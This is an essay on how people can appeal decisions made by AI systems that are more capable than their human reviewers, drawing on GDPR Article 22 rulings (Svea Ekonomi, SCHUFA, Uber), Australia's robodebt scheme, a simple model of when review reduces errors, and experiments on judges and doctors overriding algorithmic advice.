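# Contesting decisions made by AI systems more capable than their reviewers

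## What an appeal is for, and what a more capable decision-maker changes

Banks, public agencies, employers and online platforms use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to decide who gets a loan, whose benefit stops, which applicant reaches an interview and which account stays open. The usual safeguard against mistakes is an appeal, in which the person the decision is about (the affected person) objects, and a reviewer, normally a human, looks at the case again and can change the result. A decision is contestable if the affected person can challenge it and, where it is wrong, have it changed. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to contest certain automated decisions, and in 2019 the Australian government proposed contestability as a core principle of AI ethics.

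Appeals rest on the rarely stated assumption that a reviewer with the file and enough time can tell a good decision from a bad one. That assumption is in doubt when an AI system makes decisions faster and in greater numbers than the reviewer can keep up with, using better reasoning than the reviewer can follow.

### A refused loan

A customer in Finland ordered supplies from a shop that had handed its invoicing to Svea Ekonomi, a Swedish financial company. The next day, Svea Ekonomi phoned to notify him that he did not qualify for credit and would have to pay the shop directly, according to GDPR Register's *Finnish Data Protection Authority started investigation upon a data subject's complaint*. He asked for his personal data and the reasons for the decision. Svea Ekonomi refused, saying its automated decision process was a trade secret, and he complained to the Finnish data protection authority.

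The reconsideration came from a regulator, the Data Protection Ombudsman. The ombudsman classed Svea Ekonomi's online credit service as automated decision-making under the GDPR, according to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) in *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices*. The company was ordered to change how it processed personal data when assessing creditworthiness, and to tell the complainant what logic it used, what part that logic played in the decision and what the consequences were for him. He should have been given these reasons near the start, but he got them only at the end, after the ombudsman ordered it.

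Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal also reviewed the same lender's scoring. AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination* describes a method that gave men fewer points than women and Finnish speakers fewer than Swedish speakers. The applicant would have got the loan if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker. The tribunal found direct multiple discrimination and, according to Equinet's *Algorithms in credit scoring*, imposed a conditional fine of 100,000 euros.

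A lender in the European Union that turned down a similar customer today would probably have more obligations at the outset. The revised Consumer Credit Directive has applied since 20 November 2026 and, as Legal 500's *Consumer Credit Directive II (CCD2)* (2026) explains, now covers very small loans and many deferred-payment arrangements. The text published by the Council of the EU requires the lender to tell the consumer of a rejection without delay. If the lender used automated processing to assess the application, it must also disclose that, along with the right to a human assessment and the procedure for contesting the decision. The consumer can then demand a clear explanation, give their own view and request a review. A separate complaints procedure covers errors in credit databases. However, the lender conducts the review, and the directive's article on creditworthiness sets no test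 for deciding it.

*Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) found much the same sequence in 65 submissions to the Australian consultation. The affected person learns of the decision and of the right to challenge it, uses an explanation to judge whether a challenge is worth making, and follows a clear route to a review, which produces a new outcome that may itself be open to challenge. The review can be internal, by the operator (the company or public body that uses the system), or external, by a tribunal, ombudsman, regulator or court. Most submissions took this model from the review of human decisions, and few discussed whether it would suit decisions made by machines. The submissions came largely from academics and companies, so they are weak evidence of what people who lose loans or benefits would want.

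### Explanation, advice and oversight

An explanation tells the affected person why the system decided as it did. People often need one before they can challenge a decision, but an explanation alone does not change the decision. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) holds that people also need a way to request an intervention, an acknowledgement of wrongdoing and possibly a correction, in addition to any information they receive. The operator usually writes the explanation, and Lyons and colleagues point out that an operator could in theory word it to discourage challenges.

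Computer scientists also study what they call algorithmic recourse, which is advice on what a person could change to get a different answer next time, such as earning 5,000 dollars more or completing another internship. (In law, "recourse" more broadly covers any route to a correction.) *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) makes explicit that people who follow such advice trust that the first decision was correct. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) distinguish recourse, which aims at a future decision, from contestability, which aims at a past one. They add that each needs different facts, since good advice concerns things a person can change, while grounds for a challenge often lie in things nobody can easily change, such as sex or age. In the Finnish tribunal case, the fact that a woman would have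 got the loan was useless to a man as advice, but it did much to help the challenge succeed.

Huang and Grote also distinguish evidence strong enough to start a review from evidence strong enough to overturn the decision. To start a review, they ask the affected person to show only a serious possibility of error. This is sensible, but it relies on the reviewer to determine whether the error is real.

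Human oversight before a decision is different from an appeal. Many operators have an employee approve or correct the system's output before it reaches the affected person. That employee works from whatever the system supplies, whereas a person who appeals can bring a payslip or a medical report that the system never had. In *Contestable AI by Design*, Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2022) doubt that a human at the end of the chain offers much protection without the authority to depart from the output and some information beyond it. They also don't count every later intervention as contestation, because the affected person and the human in charge must be able to exchange arguments about the particular case, including arguments about why the decision is a good one.

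Much of the design research on contestable AI goes further back, to the building of the system. Alfrink and colleagues reviewed literature published between 2016 and 2021 and condensed it into five system features and six development practices. The features are:

- built-in safeguards, for example a second system outside the operator's control that checks decisions and sends disagreements to a human;
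- controls that let people correct or override an output;
- explanations, backed by a record of the model, inputs and decision rules at the time;
- a channel for requesting human review;
- documentation and other tools that let outsiders scrutinise the whole system.

The framework's practices begin before anyone writes code, with impact assessments and open argument between developers and affected groups over data and modelling choices. Quality checks follow, during development and after launch. User training and third-party oversight run throughout. The reasoning is that long before the system decides about anyone, developers settle many of the questions people would want to contest. This draws heavily on Marco Almada's idea of "contestability by design". The framework synthesises other researchers' proposals, and Alfrink and colleagues left testing it in particular applications to later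 work.

Huang and Grote prefer a narrower notion of contestability, because the information that justifies using a model on a whole population differs from the information one person needs to contest one decision. The narrower notion is more useful for working out what a reviewer can still do when the decision-maker is more capable. However, it can miss a biased training set, which may not be detectable from any single case.

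### Four purposes

Correcting the error is the obvious purpose of an appeal. The lender misread an income, the reviewer notices, and the loan goes through.

An appeal also gives the person a hearing. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) calls contestation "a credible second look" and argues that people accept decisions when they can question them and get an impartial reconsideration, with an explanation and a remedy that make sense to them. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine*, which grew out of a US workshop of officials, technologists and advocates, argues that if the law makes "medical necessity" the test for a benefit, applicants must be free to prove it with facts that the automated process left out.

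An appeal can also hold the operator accountable by forcing it to defend its decision before someone who can impose consequences, as the Finnish tribunal did with its fine. The institution can also learn about its mistakes from appeals. Lawfare notes that one challenge may uncover an error that runs through the whole system, and Alfrink and colleagues would feed appeals back to developers to show where the system goes wrong.

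An appeal can serve one of these purposes, correcting an individual error, and fail at another, getting the institution to act on what the error shows. For four years the Australian government ran a system, now known as "robodebt", that matched welfare payments against tax returns and raised debts automatically. Its letters pressed recipients to prove that they owed nothing, although the law put the burden of proof on the government. As Lyons and colleagues recount, people could appeal to an administrative tribunal, which overturned debts for reasons that applied to the whole scheme. The government kept the system running. It conceded that the scheme was unlawful and agreed to refund payments only after a class action, and by then many recipients had never contested their debts.

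A more capable decision-maker threatens some purposes of an appeal more than others. Correcting errors depends directly on the reviewer's judgment, since someone has to see that the decision was wrong. Providing a fair hearing or imposing a fine for breaking the law depends less on that judgment, though people disagree about whether an appeal that no longer corrects errors is worth having.

### Merits and legality

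Reviewers answer different questions depending on the type of review. In merits review, the reviewer decides the case afresh, such as whether a person should get a benefit or owes a debt. The reviewer weighs the evidence, often including new evidence, and can replace the original decision.

In legality review, the reviewer asks whether the decision-maker had the power to decide, followed the required procedure, and considered every factor the law requires and none that it forbids. A court that finds such a fault will usually set the decision aside and send it back, and the decision-maker may then lawfully reach the same result if it avoids the fault. Countries draw the line between the two kinds of review in different places. Judicial review in the strict sense mostly applies to public bodies, so a person in dispute with a private lender relies on discrimination, consumer or data protection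 law instead.

The Finnish tribunal reviewed the legality of the lender's decision. It had to establish which characteristics the lender scored and whether the law allowed that, but it did not have to predict whether the applicant would repay.

The distinction between reviewing a decision's merits and reviewing its legality matters a great deal when the decision-maker is the better judge. A merits reviewer repeats the system's task, which the system does better. A legality reviewer does a different task, and being better at forecasting repayment doesn't make the system better at interpreting a discrimination statute. But legality review leaves a lawful decision in place even if it is wrong. Some legal tests also require the reviewer to understand how the decision-maker reached its decision, such as the test of whether a decision was so unreasonable that no sensible authority could have made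 it.

### Number, speed and reasoning

Complaints about automated decisions tend to conflate three pressures on the reviewer, each of which can occur without the others: there are too many decisions, they take effect too quickly, and nobody can follow the reasoning.

The problem with Robodebt was its scale. A tribunal member could follow how the scheme matched payments to tax returns, and a disputed debt can wait some weeks for an answer, but the scheme put financial pressure on thousands of people. Lyons and colleagues ask how human reviewers would keep up if demand for review were high, a question that arises even when every case is easy.

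A review can be competent and prompt by normal standards and still come too late to help. Imagine a bank that blocks any first payment abroad above 1,000 euros, a simple rule that catches perhaps a handful of customers a week. One of them is at an airport desk, buying the last seat on a flight to a funeral. An employee can see within minutes that the payment is genuine, but by then the flight has closed.

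The Houston school district terminated teachers' contracts using an algorithmic measure of performance that nobody outside could check. Pursuit's *What is the law when AI makes the ‘decisions’?* (2021) reports that seven teachers and their union successfully argued that this breached their constitutional right to due process, because they lacked the information to challenge their dismissals meaningfully. The company behind the system had claimed its equations, source code and decision rules as trade secrets. The case involved few people and did not have to be resolved within minutes, so neither volume nor speed explains why the dismissals were hard to contest. Houston is still an imperfect example, because the obstacle was secrecy and a court can order disclosure. Disclosure does not solve the harder problem of reasoning that a reviewer cannot follow even with every document available.

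The pressures also need different remedies. More staff will help with the number of cases, and suspending a decision until the review is over will often deal with the problem of speed. Neither helps a reviewer who cannot tell whether the argument in a file is sound, even with a year to read it and no other files to review.

### More capable at what?

An AI system is more capable than its reviewer only relative to a task, and for an appeal the relevant task is the kind of decision under review. A lender's model may forecast defaults better than any loan officer and still be unable to detect that the file contains somebody else's debts, which the officer could discover with a phone call. The system may also be very good at the wrong task. Huang and Grote cite the use of health costs as a proxy for health needs. A model that predicts costs very well can still estimate needs poorly.

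Nothing suggests that the systems in Finland, Australia or Houston were better judges than the people who reviewed them. Those cases are good evidence about volume, secrecy and official stubbornness, but not about what happens when a system reasons better than the tribunal reviewing it.

AI has improved a great deal on some tasks in a short time. FrontierMath is a collection of difficult mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. When Epoch launched its hardest tier in July 2025, the best system solved about 5% of the problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set (QbitAI, 2026, *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*), and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

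We can't assume that figure holds for loans and benefits. Researchers have tested skill at deciding claims about people far less than skill at mathematics or code, and these decisions are harder to mark than a mathematics problem, which has an answer to check against. Deciding a benefit claim means applying a statute to a person whose circumstances may have changed since someone compiled the file. Often the closest thing to an answer key is another human reviewer's decision, which may be wrong if the reviewer is the weaker judge.

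## When a less accurate human reviewer still improves the outcome

A human reviewer who is less accurate than an AI system can still improve the outcome, because the reviewer sees only the decisions that people appeal. If people mostly appeal when something has gone wrong, errors are far more common among those decisions than in the system's output as a whole. Whether review helps then depends on how common errors are among appeals and how often the reviewer makes mistakes.

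### The break-even point

Suppose every case has a right answer and only two possible outcomes, such as granting or refusing a benefit. Let *e* be the share of appealed decisions that are wrong, and *r* the share of cases the reviewer gets right. Assume for now that the reviewer is equally accurate whether the system was right or wrong (independent errors), that both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, and that the reviewer overturns every decision they disagree with.

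The reviewer corrects a wrong decision in a share *e* × *r* of appeals and overturns a correct one in a share (1 − *e*) × (1 − *r*). Subtracting the second share from the first gives the net reduction in errors, *e* + *r* − 1. Review therefore reduces errors only if the system's error rate on appealed cases, *e*, exceeds the reviewer's, 1 − *r*.

Suppose a reviewer who is right 85% of the time hears 1,000 appeals. If 2% of the appealed decisions are wrong, the reviewer fixes 17 of the 20 errors but also overturns 147 correct decisions, so errors rise from 20 to 150. If 20% are wrong, because people appeal when they know something is wrong, the reviewer fixes 170 errors and overturns 120 correct decisions, so errors fall from 200 to 150. This reviewer reduces errors only when more than 15% of the appealed decisions are wrong.

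Suppose a system makes 20,000 decisions and gets 400 of them (2%) wrong. If 200 of those 400 people appeal, along with 800 of the 19,600 people whose decisions were correct, the system was right in only 80% of the appealed cases. A reviewer who is right in 85% of those cases therefore improves the outcome, even though the system is right 98% of the time overall. This only works if people can tell when a decision about them is wrong, and the benefit weakens if appealing becomes so easy that nearly everyone does it.

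The overturn rate (the share of appealed decisions that review reverses) is a poor guide to whether review is working. In the 2% case, the reviewer overturns 164 decisions in 1,000, and about nine in ten of those reversals are mistakes, even though the overturn rate might suggest a healthy appeal system.

An accuracy of 85% may also be too high. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 22,361 misdemeanour bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. Similar cases ended the same way 76% of the time when one magistrate decided both, but only about 55% of the time when different magistrates did. If two magistrates were right equally often and erred independently, 55% agreement would imply that each was right about 66% of the time, which puts the break-even point at 34%. This estimate is rough because cases that look alike in the data can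 differ in ways that matter.

### Relaxing the assumptions

A person who appeals often brings new evidence. Manchanda and colleagues looked for rulings that no simple rule could explain given the magistrate's other decisions, and found them in 2% to 33% of cases, depending on the magistrate. They checked a sample against the hearing records and traced each one to a data error, charges from outside the county, or a detail that the magistrate mentioned but the database lacked. An appellant can often supply facts like these.

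If a new payslip raises the reviewer's accuracy to 99%, review reduces errors whenever more than 1% of appealed decisions are wrong. If 2% are wrong, the reviewer corrects about 20 errors per 1,000 appeals and wrongly overturns about 10 correct decisions. The reviewer has more evidence than the system had, but doesn't reason better. A more capable system might do at least as well with the same payslip, so new evidence is a strong reason to reopen a case but a weaker reason to give it to a human.

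The reviewer can also overturn decisions only when confident. Suppose they then correct half of the wrong decisions and reverse only 0.5% of the correct ones. In the 2% case, they fix 10 errors and introduce about 5. A cautious reviewer can therefore improve the outcome where one who acts on every disagreement makes it worse, though half of the original errors remain.

Reviewers may also defer to the system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes automation bias as a tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. This bias can lead people to follow wrong advice and miss problems that the machine failed to flag. The report cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI more favourably.

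Giving way to the system can make harmful review less harmful. A reviewer who gives way at random in half of all disagreements fixes half as many errors but also overturns half as many correct decisions. Giving way does damage when the system is most persuasive in the cases it gets wrong.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested this with 46 dermatology doctors. Each doctor answered multiple-choice questions alone, then saw a language model's answer and its sources, rated whether the sources supported the answer, and gave a final answer. Over 736 decisions, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

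When the doctor was right and the model was wrong, doctors who saw no support for the model in the sources kept their own answer 92% of the time. Those who thought a source backed the model kept theirs in only 8 of 23 cases (34.8%). Doctors also accepted correct advice more often when they thought a source supported it, 76.9% of the time compared with 34%. The number of cases is small, and the researchers did not assign perceived support at random, so harder questions may explain part of the difference.

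Suppose a reviewer of 1,000 appeals, 20% of them justified, responded to well-referenced decisions as these doctors did. The reviewer would correct about 59 errors, down from 170, and wrongly overturn about 28 correct decisions, down from 120. Review would still reduce errors overall, but 141 of the 200 people with justified appeals would lose.

Blind spots that reviewers share with the system are harder to detect. Suppose an agency tests its reviewers on ordinary files, nearly all of which the system decided correctly, and finds that they are right about 85% of the time. They might still be right only half the time on the files the system got wrong, perhaps because both rely on the same mistaken record. If 20% of appeals are justified, then for every 1,000 appeals the reviewers would correct 100 errors and overturn 120 correct decisions. Review would do harm even though the test results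 suggested it would help, because its effect depends on how accurate reviewers are on appealed cases.

Finally, the two kinds of error rarely do equal harm. Most people who appeal a benefit decision have been refused, so a reviewer who overturns the decision awards money to someone who may or may not be entitled to it. In the 2% case, the reviewer makes 147 wrongful awards while correcting 17 wrongful refusals. That is worth doing only if a wrongful refusal is at least nine times as bad as a wrongful award, which it may well be for someone who would otherwise lose their home.

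The same question arises with bail. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an early analysis of an experiment in Wisconsin, concluded that a risk score's recommendations might be too severe unless a community gives enough weight to preventing missed court dates and new crimes. Neither the score nor the reviewer's accuracy can determine how much weight the community should give them.

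### Judges who overrule risk scores

Bail decisions provide some of the best evidence on officials who can overrule an algorithm. In many American courts, a risk score predicts whether a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again if released before trial, and a judge can follow or ignore its recommendation. Researchers can't simply count the judge's mistakes, because nobody learns what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

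Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied a large mid-Atlantic city where cases reach judges almost at random. Some judges release more defendants than others, so the researchers could estimate how defendants jailed by stricter judges would have behaved if released. They then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that leniency alone would not count as a mistake.

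The 62 judges overrode 18% of the recommendations in 37,855 cases, including more than half of the recommendations to detain. Their overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than chance.

The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They used the recorded facts much as their colleagues did, but seemed to make better use of information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also jailed more low-risk defendants after hearing the case of another defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. New information therefore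 helps only if the reviewer can tell what is relevant.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a contrasting result from a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. Judges received a risk score, based on nine factors covering age and criminal history, in a randomly chosen half of 1,891 cases. Their decisions differed from the score's recommendation in about 30% of cases when they didn't see it and about 24% when they did. Seeing the score made no significant difference to their accuracy. However, following it automatically would have produced more mistakes about missed court dates and new violent crime than leaving the decision to the judges, particularly more cash bail for people who would have stayed out of trouble.

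These results are compatible because most judges in the first study predicted less accurately than the algorithm, while the judges in the second predicted more accurately. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reports the same pattern across 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, mostly before the current generation of language models. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. When the human was the better performer, the combination did 0.46 standard deviations better than the human alone. When the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone.

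One of the studies in that analysis used the same design for several tasks. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time, the AI was right 73% of the time, and people who saw its advice were right 69% of the time. When classifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%.

If reviewers had always imposed their own answer, as the simple condition assumes, the combined scores would have been 55% and 81%. Both groups did better than that because they sometimes took the AI's advice. But for the hotel reviews, using the AI's answers without human review would have been even better. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task are also worse at knowing when to trust themselves.

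The judges in the mid-Atlantic city overrode the algorithm too often, so automation bias doesn't explain all of this. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of the research on risk scores, found no sign that judges rely on them too much, and one sentencing study found that the scores' influence declined over time. But in a natural experiment, Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* found that a lenient recommendation increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. One possible reason is that a judge who follows the recommendation is easier to excuse if the defendant reoffends.

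A risk score is a number with a short list of factors and no supporting argument, though, so these studies provide little evidence about reviewers who face a fluent and detailed explanation.

### Reviewers of language models

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments closer to that situation. In the first, 192 people recruited online discussed difficult questions with GPT-4, which answered about 75% of them correctly. The researchers told participants that the model was usually but not always right. Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers, which improved their accuracy when the model was wrong, but not overall.

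In the second experiment, two groups read long answers from the model and checked them online, one with guidance from the model on how to check. Both groups became more confident in the answers after checking them, even when the answers were wrong.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a language model had outperformed both the model alone and people alone. On factual questions, participants who continued the conversation beyond one exchange were less likely to answer correctly. The likely explanation is that people answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest, which requires no skill at finding flaws in the model's reasoning. That advantage shrinks as models can answer more of the questions that people can. An appellant's knowledge of private facts doesn't lose its value in the same way, because a model's training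 data wouldn't include, for example, the fact that the appellant changed jobs last month.

*AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark of AI second opinions in medicine, reviews trials with doctors that found similar results. In one randomised trial, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone. In another, doctors with GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care but took longer, and did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone. A 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues tested AI as a first opinion and as a second opinion. Doctors did better with either arrangement than with conventional resources, but again did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

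The dermatology study fits too. Its counts imply that the model alone was right in about 87.5% of the 736 decisions, compared with 82.6% for the doctors who had its help. A hospital that cared only about the number of correct answers would have done better using the model's answers unchanged.

### Green's case against oversight rules

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Ben Green (2021) uses this kind of evidence to argue that none of the human oversight rules he surveyed offers reliable protection, because people are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong. The rules come from 41 documents, mostly laws, bills and official guidance. Some restrict decisions made solely by machine, others insist that officials keep their discretion, and others require human involvement to be "meaningful".

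He makes the same objection to review after the fact, and adds that the affected person has to start the process after the harm has begun. Many people don't know how to ask for a review or can't afford to, and a remedy may be slow.

Green also claims that oversight rules make matters worse by legitimising bad systems. If everyone assumes that a human will catch the errors, an agency can adopt a system that it could not otherwise defend. The Wisconsin Supreme Court, for example, allowed judges to use a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld one man's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same sentence without the score. Green points out that a score is useful only if it changes some sentences, and it then needs a better defence than the judge's freedom to ignore it.

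Oversight also shifts blame to junior staff. When Detroit police arrested the wrong man after a faulty facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, although he himself said the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the vendors more responsible, since they chose to use the system.

Green accepts that more training, more time and better-designed tools would probably help reviewers somewhat. According to the research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), making people decide before they see the machine's answer reduces over-reliance. The same research suggests that explanations also reduce it when checking the answer is easier than solving the problem from scratch.

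The experiments only partly support this reply. The dermatology doctors committed to an answer first but still abandoned 15 of 23 correct answers when a source seemed to back the model. Recchia's participants had time to check the model's answers online and became more confident in wrong answers as well as right ones. Angelova and colleagues think judges could be taught which facts to consider, but they haven't tested this. Green cites evidence that training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it.

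Public pressure seems less promising. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote, but missed court dates and new arrests barely changed.

The evidence for making corrections easy is better. If people correct fewer errors when correcting takes effort, a form that requires three pages of reasons to overturn a decision but one click to uphold it will leave more wrong decisions in place. Some of the agencies in Green's survey require written reasons and a supervisor's approval for an override, which may prevent careless reversals but also discourage justified ones.

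Green is probably right about officials who check a stream of routine decisions, where errors are rare and the official has little information that the system lacked. His objection is weaker against appeals. None of these experiments included an affected person who chose to object and brought a document that the system didn't have. A less accurate reviewer is most likely to help under those conditions.

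Green's claim about legitimacy doesn't depend on how good reviewers are. He supports it with cases, and these experiments can't test it. Robodebt is another example, because the tribunal correctly overturned debts and the government kept the scheme running. Green notes that better reviewers could even make an unjust system easier to defend.

Green would require agencies to prove, before they adopt a system, that human oversight improves its decisions. Agencies would run experiments with lay people and then with the officials who will oversee the system. The public or an elected body would have to approve the agency's case, and the agency would monitor overrides afterwards. An appeal body could run a similar test by giving its reviewers old appeals whose right answers later became clear. The test would need plenty of cases that the system got wrong, or it would miss the blind spots that the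 reviewers share with the system.

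## What courts and regulators demand of the human reviewer

Few laws require the proof Green wants that human review improves a system's decisions. Most instead set conditions for the reviewer, such as the power to change the result, access to the file and some understanding of the system. In Europe these conditions come largely from Article 22 of the GDPR, and courts and regulators have interpreted them in disputes about credit scores and Uber drivers.

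### How Article 22 works

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing someone credit or cutting off their income qualifies. The trade publication PPC Land (2026) points out that choosing which advertisement to show someone generally doesn't. The EU's Court of Justice reads the article as a prohibition that binds the operator even if nobody objects, although the wording suggests a right that people must invoke.

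The law firm Hogan Lovells lists three exceptions that let an operator decide automatically: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, the law permits it, or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the operator must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. When a law permits the decision, that law must provide suitable safeguards, which Article 22 doesn't list. Someone who loses a benefit may therefore have different rights from someone who is refused a loan.

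The rights to intervention, a hearing and a challenge amount to a basic appeal. A suspended driver can ask for a person to review the case, explain that a closed road caused the detour, and argue that the suspension was wrong. But Article 22 leaves most of the appeal's design open. The reviewer can be the operator's own employee, even the one who handled the case before. The article also doesn't specify whether the reviewer should decide the case afresh or only look for a legal fault. The GDPR's general deadline gives operators one month to tell people what they have done about such a request, and up to two more months if the request is complex.

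If an employee plays a meaningful part in a decision before it takes effect, the decision isn't solely automated and Article 22 doesn't apply, as the Dutch data protection authority explains in a press release, *Better decision-making with AI* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025). The affected person then has no right under that article to contest the decision, although another law may provide one, as the Consumer Credit Directive does for borrowers. Operators therefore have good reason to involve an employee and to overstate that employee's role.

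EU guidelines on Article 22 of the GDPR require oversight to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", as quoted in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions* by the Spanish regulator AEPD. The person responsible needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

In a survey that the Dutch authority published in April 2026, nearly two in five residents of the Netherlands didn't know they had the right to ask for human intervention, PPC Land reports.

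### SCHUFA and the lender who follows the score

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores people on how likely they are to repay loans and supplies the scores to lenders. After a lender turned down a loan application, the applicant asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but withheld the weight it gave to each factor. It also argued that only the lender had made a decision.

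In December 2023, in case C-634/21, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that producing a credit score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led lenders to refuse a loan in almost every case. The Court wanted to close a gap in protection. SCHUFA, the agency that produced the score, argued that it hadn't decided anything. On that view, it would owe the applicant no explanation, and the lender could not give one because it didn't know how the score was calculated.

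The ruling covers refusals signed by an employee. According to a Dutch government summary published by the country's senate (Eerste Kamer, 2025), Article 22 applies when the outcome depends mainly on the automated score, even if a human makes the final decision.

Under this ruling, the more accurate a score becomes, the more sense it makes for a lender to rely on it, and the more likely Article 22 is to apply. That helps the affected person, who regains the right to contest the decision. But the ruling leaves open how much reliance is enough for Article 22 to apply, and it doesn't distinguish a loan officer who follows the score after careful thought from one who never opens the file.

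Regulators and courts have since applied Article 22 to similar arrangements. According to PPC Land, Austria's data protection authority ruled automated credit scoring indicators unlawful in September 2025. In August 2026 a Berlin court upheld an order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks before visiting customers' homes.

The Dutch authority was more permissive about how agencies choose which cases to investigate. It advised the government that agencies could use algorithms to select people for checks without specific legislation, if an official then meaningfully assessed each case (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2024). The agency would also have to test for discrimination beforehand and periodically afterwards. Such a system therefore stays outside Article 22 only if the official's assessment counts as meaningful human intervention.

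### The team in Krakow

On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had to decide how real Uber's human assessment was when it deactivated several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. The deactivations cost the drivers much of their income. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that Uber had no personal contact with the drivers and never heard their side. Uber argued that the decisions weren't solely automated because members of its Risk team in Krakow had investigated each case by hand after receiving a fraud signal.

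The court did not accept this. Uber had failed to show that the team's work was much more than a symbolic act. It gave no examples or figures for cases in which the team had contacted a driver after a warning and a temporary block, and then used the conversation to decide whether to make the deactivation permanent. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's note on the case, reports the conclusion that the decisions were solely automated. (WageIndicator's closing paragraph gives the opposite result, which conflicts with its own account of the reasoning.)

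Eurofound, an EU agency that studies working conditions, reports that the court also rejected Uber's attempt to withhold relevant information as a trade secret. Uber didn't fully comply with the order that followed. In October 2023 an Amsterdam court held it liable for 584,000 euros in penalty payments (Faragher, 2023, *Uber fined after ‘robo-firing’ drivers*).

The judgment puts the burden on the operator to show what its employees did, and a job title and a description of the process are not enough. The court looked mostly for evidence about procedure, such as whether anyone spoke to the driver and whether the conversation could affect the result. An employee who cannot understand the fraud model could still ring the driver, learn about the closed road and lift the block. Even a brilliant analyst might fail the court's test if they checked every case without speaking to the driver or keeping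 a record.

The court gave two related judgments that day. In one, according to WageIndicator, drivers asked Uber about its systems for matching them with passengers, setting prices in advance and averaging their ratings. In the other, drivers for Ola, another ride-hailing company, asked about a "fraud probability score", an "earning profile" and the allocation of rides. Much of the Ola dispute was about whether these processes significantly affected drivers, not about the quality of any human review. The court held that several of the processes in the two cases were automated decisions covered by Article 22.

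Ride allocation is hard to contest through individual appeals, because by the time a reviewer has considered why a driver didn't get a trip, another driver has completed it. The foundation WIE International has brought the issue back to court in a class action against Uber. The foundation claims that Uber breaches Article 22 by setting drivers' pay and allocating rides automatically, according to a document published by the Dutch judiciary.

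### The fine on Uber

The largest penalty for automated decisions about workers began with a complaint in France. In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, complained to the French data protection authority, CNIL, on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers, and it added to the complaint in 2021. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) lists automated suspensions among several grievances. The Dutch authority took over the investigation because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands.

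In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber 824,990,000 euros. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's systems temporarily deactivated drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings between 2018 and 2022. If ratings stayed low, the deactivation became permanent. The authority found that these decisions were fully automated and that Uber had not told drivers enough about them. It also found that Uber had since stopped the violations.

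Uber disputes important parts of this. In *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Sterling of Reuters quotes the company as saying that its policies include human reviews and let drivers dispute suspensions. Uber says it never automated a permanent deactivation and that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief. The suspected fraud included taking needless detours to raise the fare and accepting trips without meaning to complete them. Uber also considers the fine disproportionate, partly because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021.

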